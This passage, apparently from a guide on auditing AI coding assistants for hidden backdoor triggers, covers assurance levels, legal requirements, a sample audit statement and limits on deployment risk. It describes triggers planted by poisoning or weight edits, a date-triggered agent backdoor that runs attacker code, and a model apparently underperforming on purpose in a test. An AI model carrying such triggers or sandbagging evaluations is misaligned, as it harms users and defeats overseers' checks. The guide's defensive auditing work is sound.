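|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks, mostly sending prompts to one system | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and some training data | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with all the models' weights, the training data and computing records | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
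| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams | Evasion methods unknown to the people who designed the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4. They would need logs that reveal any tampering, access to the training data and weights, and evidence that the computing hardware is what the company says it is. They would also make unannounced inspections, destroy samples of hardware to look for hidden changes, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered this infeasible, but thought it might become possible in late 2027 if substantial investment began soon.

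The coding assistant's audit does not fit any of these levels. The auditor has the full weights, a degree of access that Brundage and colleagues expect only at AAL-3 and above, but has examined one file and relied on the supplier's account of how the assistant was trained. Calling this an AAL-3 audit because of the access would be misleading.

The auditor should state in words what access they had to the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that to interpret an audit's results, readers need to know what access the auditor had and which methods they used. They consider black-box testing unreliable for finding backdoors. They add that a developer who knows the tests can change a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

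Even an AAL-4 audit would not prove that the assistant has no trigger. It could establish what data the supplier used, but poisoned data can look harmless on inspection.

### What Illinois will require

A law that the governor of Illinois signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the similar laws in California and New York have no such requirement.

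The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks and to assess the developer's internal controls, but not to search for hidden triggers. A framework is the developer's published account of how it manages catastrophic risks. The act defines these as certain incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A trigger that adds ordinary security flaws to code would rarely cause that much harm.

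The audit could still cover triggers indirectly. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, and the auditor would check that the developer follows that description. If a developer promised in its framework to search for triggers, the auditor would also check that it had done so. The act sets no minimum sensitivity for such a search.

The act almost certainly would not apply to the coding assistant's supplier, because it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, a model with 7 billion weights would have to train on about 2,400 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

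### How developers and governments word negative results

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. Anthropic found "no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals", and ruled such goals out with "high but not perfect confidence". The evidence came from simulated scenarios, study of the model's internal activity, monitoring of early use and outside testing. As the developer, Anthropic also knew how it had trained the model.

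The conclusion is about goals the model would pursue across many situations. Anthropic states separately that it knows of no way to rule out misbehaviour in untested situations. It expects backdoors from deliberately poisoned data to be "especially difficult to catch", and the report gives no estimate of how often its tests would miss them.

Anthropic also disclosed a test that had not worked. It was meant to measure whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would never see it. The model performed so far below its apparent ability that Anthropic had no confidence in the results. An auditor who left out such a test would make the audit's coverage look better than it was.

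Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports "no new concerning alignment properties" relative to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. A comparative statement like this depends on the earlier assessment, just as a match with the public model depends on that model's history.

Government evaluators sometimes disclose more about the test. NIST, the US standards institute, reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It also reported that the network had no active defenders. Readers need the number of attempts because an evaluator who stopped after five could easily have reported no successes.

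The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 achieved no full exploits in the same evaluation, while the leading US models achieved them in 20 of 41 tasks. The US models' success shows that full exploits were possible and that the scoring could recognise them. Testing a trigger search on planted triggers provides a similar check on a negative result, although this evaluation measured an ability, and hidden triggers are harder to audit for.

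Evaluators can also state in a finding which condition they tested. CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI, found that an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An evaluator who tested only in English and reported "little censorship" would have misled Chinese-speaking users.

### The statement for the coding assistant

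Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit report give its scope, exclusions, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. The case here is invented, including the dates, the threshold and the firing rates of the planted triggers. The auditor could write the following, with the details in appendices.

> We tested one file of weights between 2 and 20 November 2026. Appendix 1 gives its hash, the operator's instructions and the settings. We looked for triggers that raise the rate of security flaws by at least 20 percentage points, counting only flaws that our automated checks recognise. We fixed the threshold, tasks and scoring rules before testing. We had full access to the weights, but the supplier did not give us its fine-tuning data. We confirmed that our copy of the public base model came from its developer, but we do not know what data that developer used. We ran each of the 50,000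 tokens in the vocabulary three times, each time before a different coding task. In our opinion, no single token is a trigger that works on 70% or more of tasks like these. A trigger that worked on exactly 70% would have escaped all three runs 2.7% of the time. We also wrote and ran 5,000 cases to look for triggers based on dates, topics and organisations. Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the assistant has a trigger of this kind, but our assurance is substantially lower than for single tokens. We ran one million of the 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens and found no trigger, but this is too few to support a conclusion about exact pairs, and we give none. In a blind test on other models, the same procedure flagged 19 of 20 single-token triggers, none of 20 exact pairs, 6 of 20 triggers that combined a date, a topic and an organisation, and 4 of 80 models without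 triggers. The organisers planted the triggers with poisoned examples and by editing weights, and the triggers had firing rates between 60% and 100%. On 1,000 ordinary tasks, the assistant's rate of flawed code was 0.4 percentage points higher than the public model's. This does not establish that the two models are equivalent within our margin of 2 points, and even a match would not rule out a trigger that both share. We give no conclusion on longer phrases, input length, earlier turns of a conversation, or any behaviour other than the listed flaws. A supplier who knew our plan could have chosen a trigger outside it. This statement covers only the file and configuration in Appendix 1, and Appendix 2 lists the events that end its validity.

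### A misleading version

Now suppose the supplier condenses the statement for its website. The table marks the sentences that overreach.

| Supplier's sentence | Does it overreach? | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Independent auditors ran over 1.1 million tests and found no trigger." | **Yes, by omission** | The count is correct, but 87% of the runs were random pairs, which had almost no chance of finding an exact pair |
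| "The assistant is free of hidden backdoors." | **Yes** | The auditor gave a positive conclusion only on single tokens that work reliably |
| "The audit method detects 95% of backdoors." | **Yes** | It flagged 95% of the planted single-token triggers, but only 25 of all 60 planted triggers |
| "The assistant is as safe as the trusted model it came from." | **Yes** | The comparison did not establish equivalence, and nobody has shown that the public model is clean |
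| "The auditors had full access to the weights." | No | The sentence is true, but a fair summary would add that they did not have the training data |
| "All future updates will meet the same standard." | **Yes** | The auditor tested one file |

Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company publishes a summary, the auditor should attest that it is fair. A fair summary could be as short as this: "Tests of this file found no single word or symbol that reliably makes the assistant write insecure code. The same tests would miss most triggers of other kinds." The company's contract could also require the supplier to publish the full statement alongside any summary.

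### What ends the statement's validity

If the auditor made no mistakes, the statement remains a correct record of what the auditor did in November, but the company's reason to apply it to the assistant it is using can lapse. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, though they say there is no agreement yet on how large a change should require a new review.

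| Event | Why it matters | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier releases new weights or trains the assistant further | Training can add a trigger or activate a dormant one | Repeat every test on the new file |
| Someone quantises the model, which means rounding its weights to save memory | Rounding changes the model's answers, and an attacker could design a trigger that appears only afterwards | Repeat every test on the quantised file |
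| The company changes the operator's instructions | The auditor tried every candidate with the old instructions, and the new ones could themselves contain a trigger | Repeat the tests with the new instructions |
| The company connects new tools | The assistant can now receive text and take actions that nobody tested | Add tests that use the tools |
| Researchers publish a better search method | It may find triggers that the earlier searches missed | Run the new method on the stored file |
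| Someone finds evidence that the public model is tainted | The assistant may have inherited its trigger | Withdraw the comparison and test the assistant for that trigger |
| The checks turn out to miss a type of flaw | Some answers that passed may contain it | Score the stored answers again |
| A user reports triggered behaviour | The statement may already be wrong | Suspend the statement and investigate |

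The declared tests are quick to repeat, so the auditor can rerun them whenever the hash changes, without arguing about whether the change is large enough to matter. The blind test takes much longer, but the auditor needs to repeat it only if the search procedure changes, or if the new assistant differs so much from the planted-trigger models that the old miss rate may no longer apply.

New evidence can make a careful audit statement out of date even if the model stays the same. After incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic evaluated the specific behaviours involved, such as recklessness, and Claude Mythos 5 appeared to perform unusually poorly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment after disclosing such incidents. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still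 supported its earlier verdict of "very low", but was less certain than before.

Nobody can predict when a better search method will appear, so the statement should also have an expiry date. Six months would be reasonable for the coding assistant, given how quickly researchers have been publishing new methods.

### Using the assistant with the risk that remains

If the company decides to use the assistant, it should assume that a trigger may have escaped the audit and limit the damage one could do. Microsoft's researchers showed how serious this could be with a backdoor that took changes to fewer than ten rarely active neurons, the small computing units inside a model. In their example, a change of date could make an agent download and run an attacker's code with whatever permissions it already had. As Help Net Security reports, Microsoft recommends four precautions:

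- Give the agent only the permissions it needs.
- Run the code it writes in an isolated environment.
- Restrict its connections to outside networks.
- Require a person to approve actions with serious consequences, such as changing permissions.

These precautions limit what the assistant can do by itself, but its finished code can still carry a security flaw out of the isolated environment. The company therefore also needs to run security checks on the code before releasing it, and those checks must not depend on the assistant or its supplier. A person should review the most sensitive code, such as the part that handles passwords.

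The company should also keep secure logs of the assistant's prompts, answers and actions, and watch for flaws that cluster around a date, a customer or a topic. If a trigger fires, the logs will contain the input that set it off.
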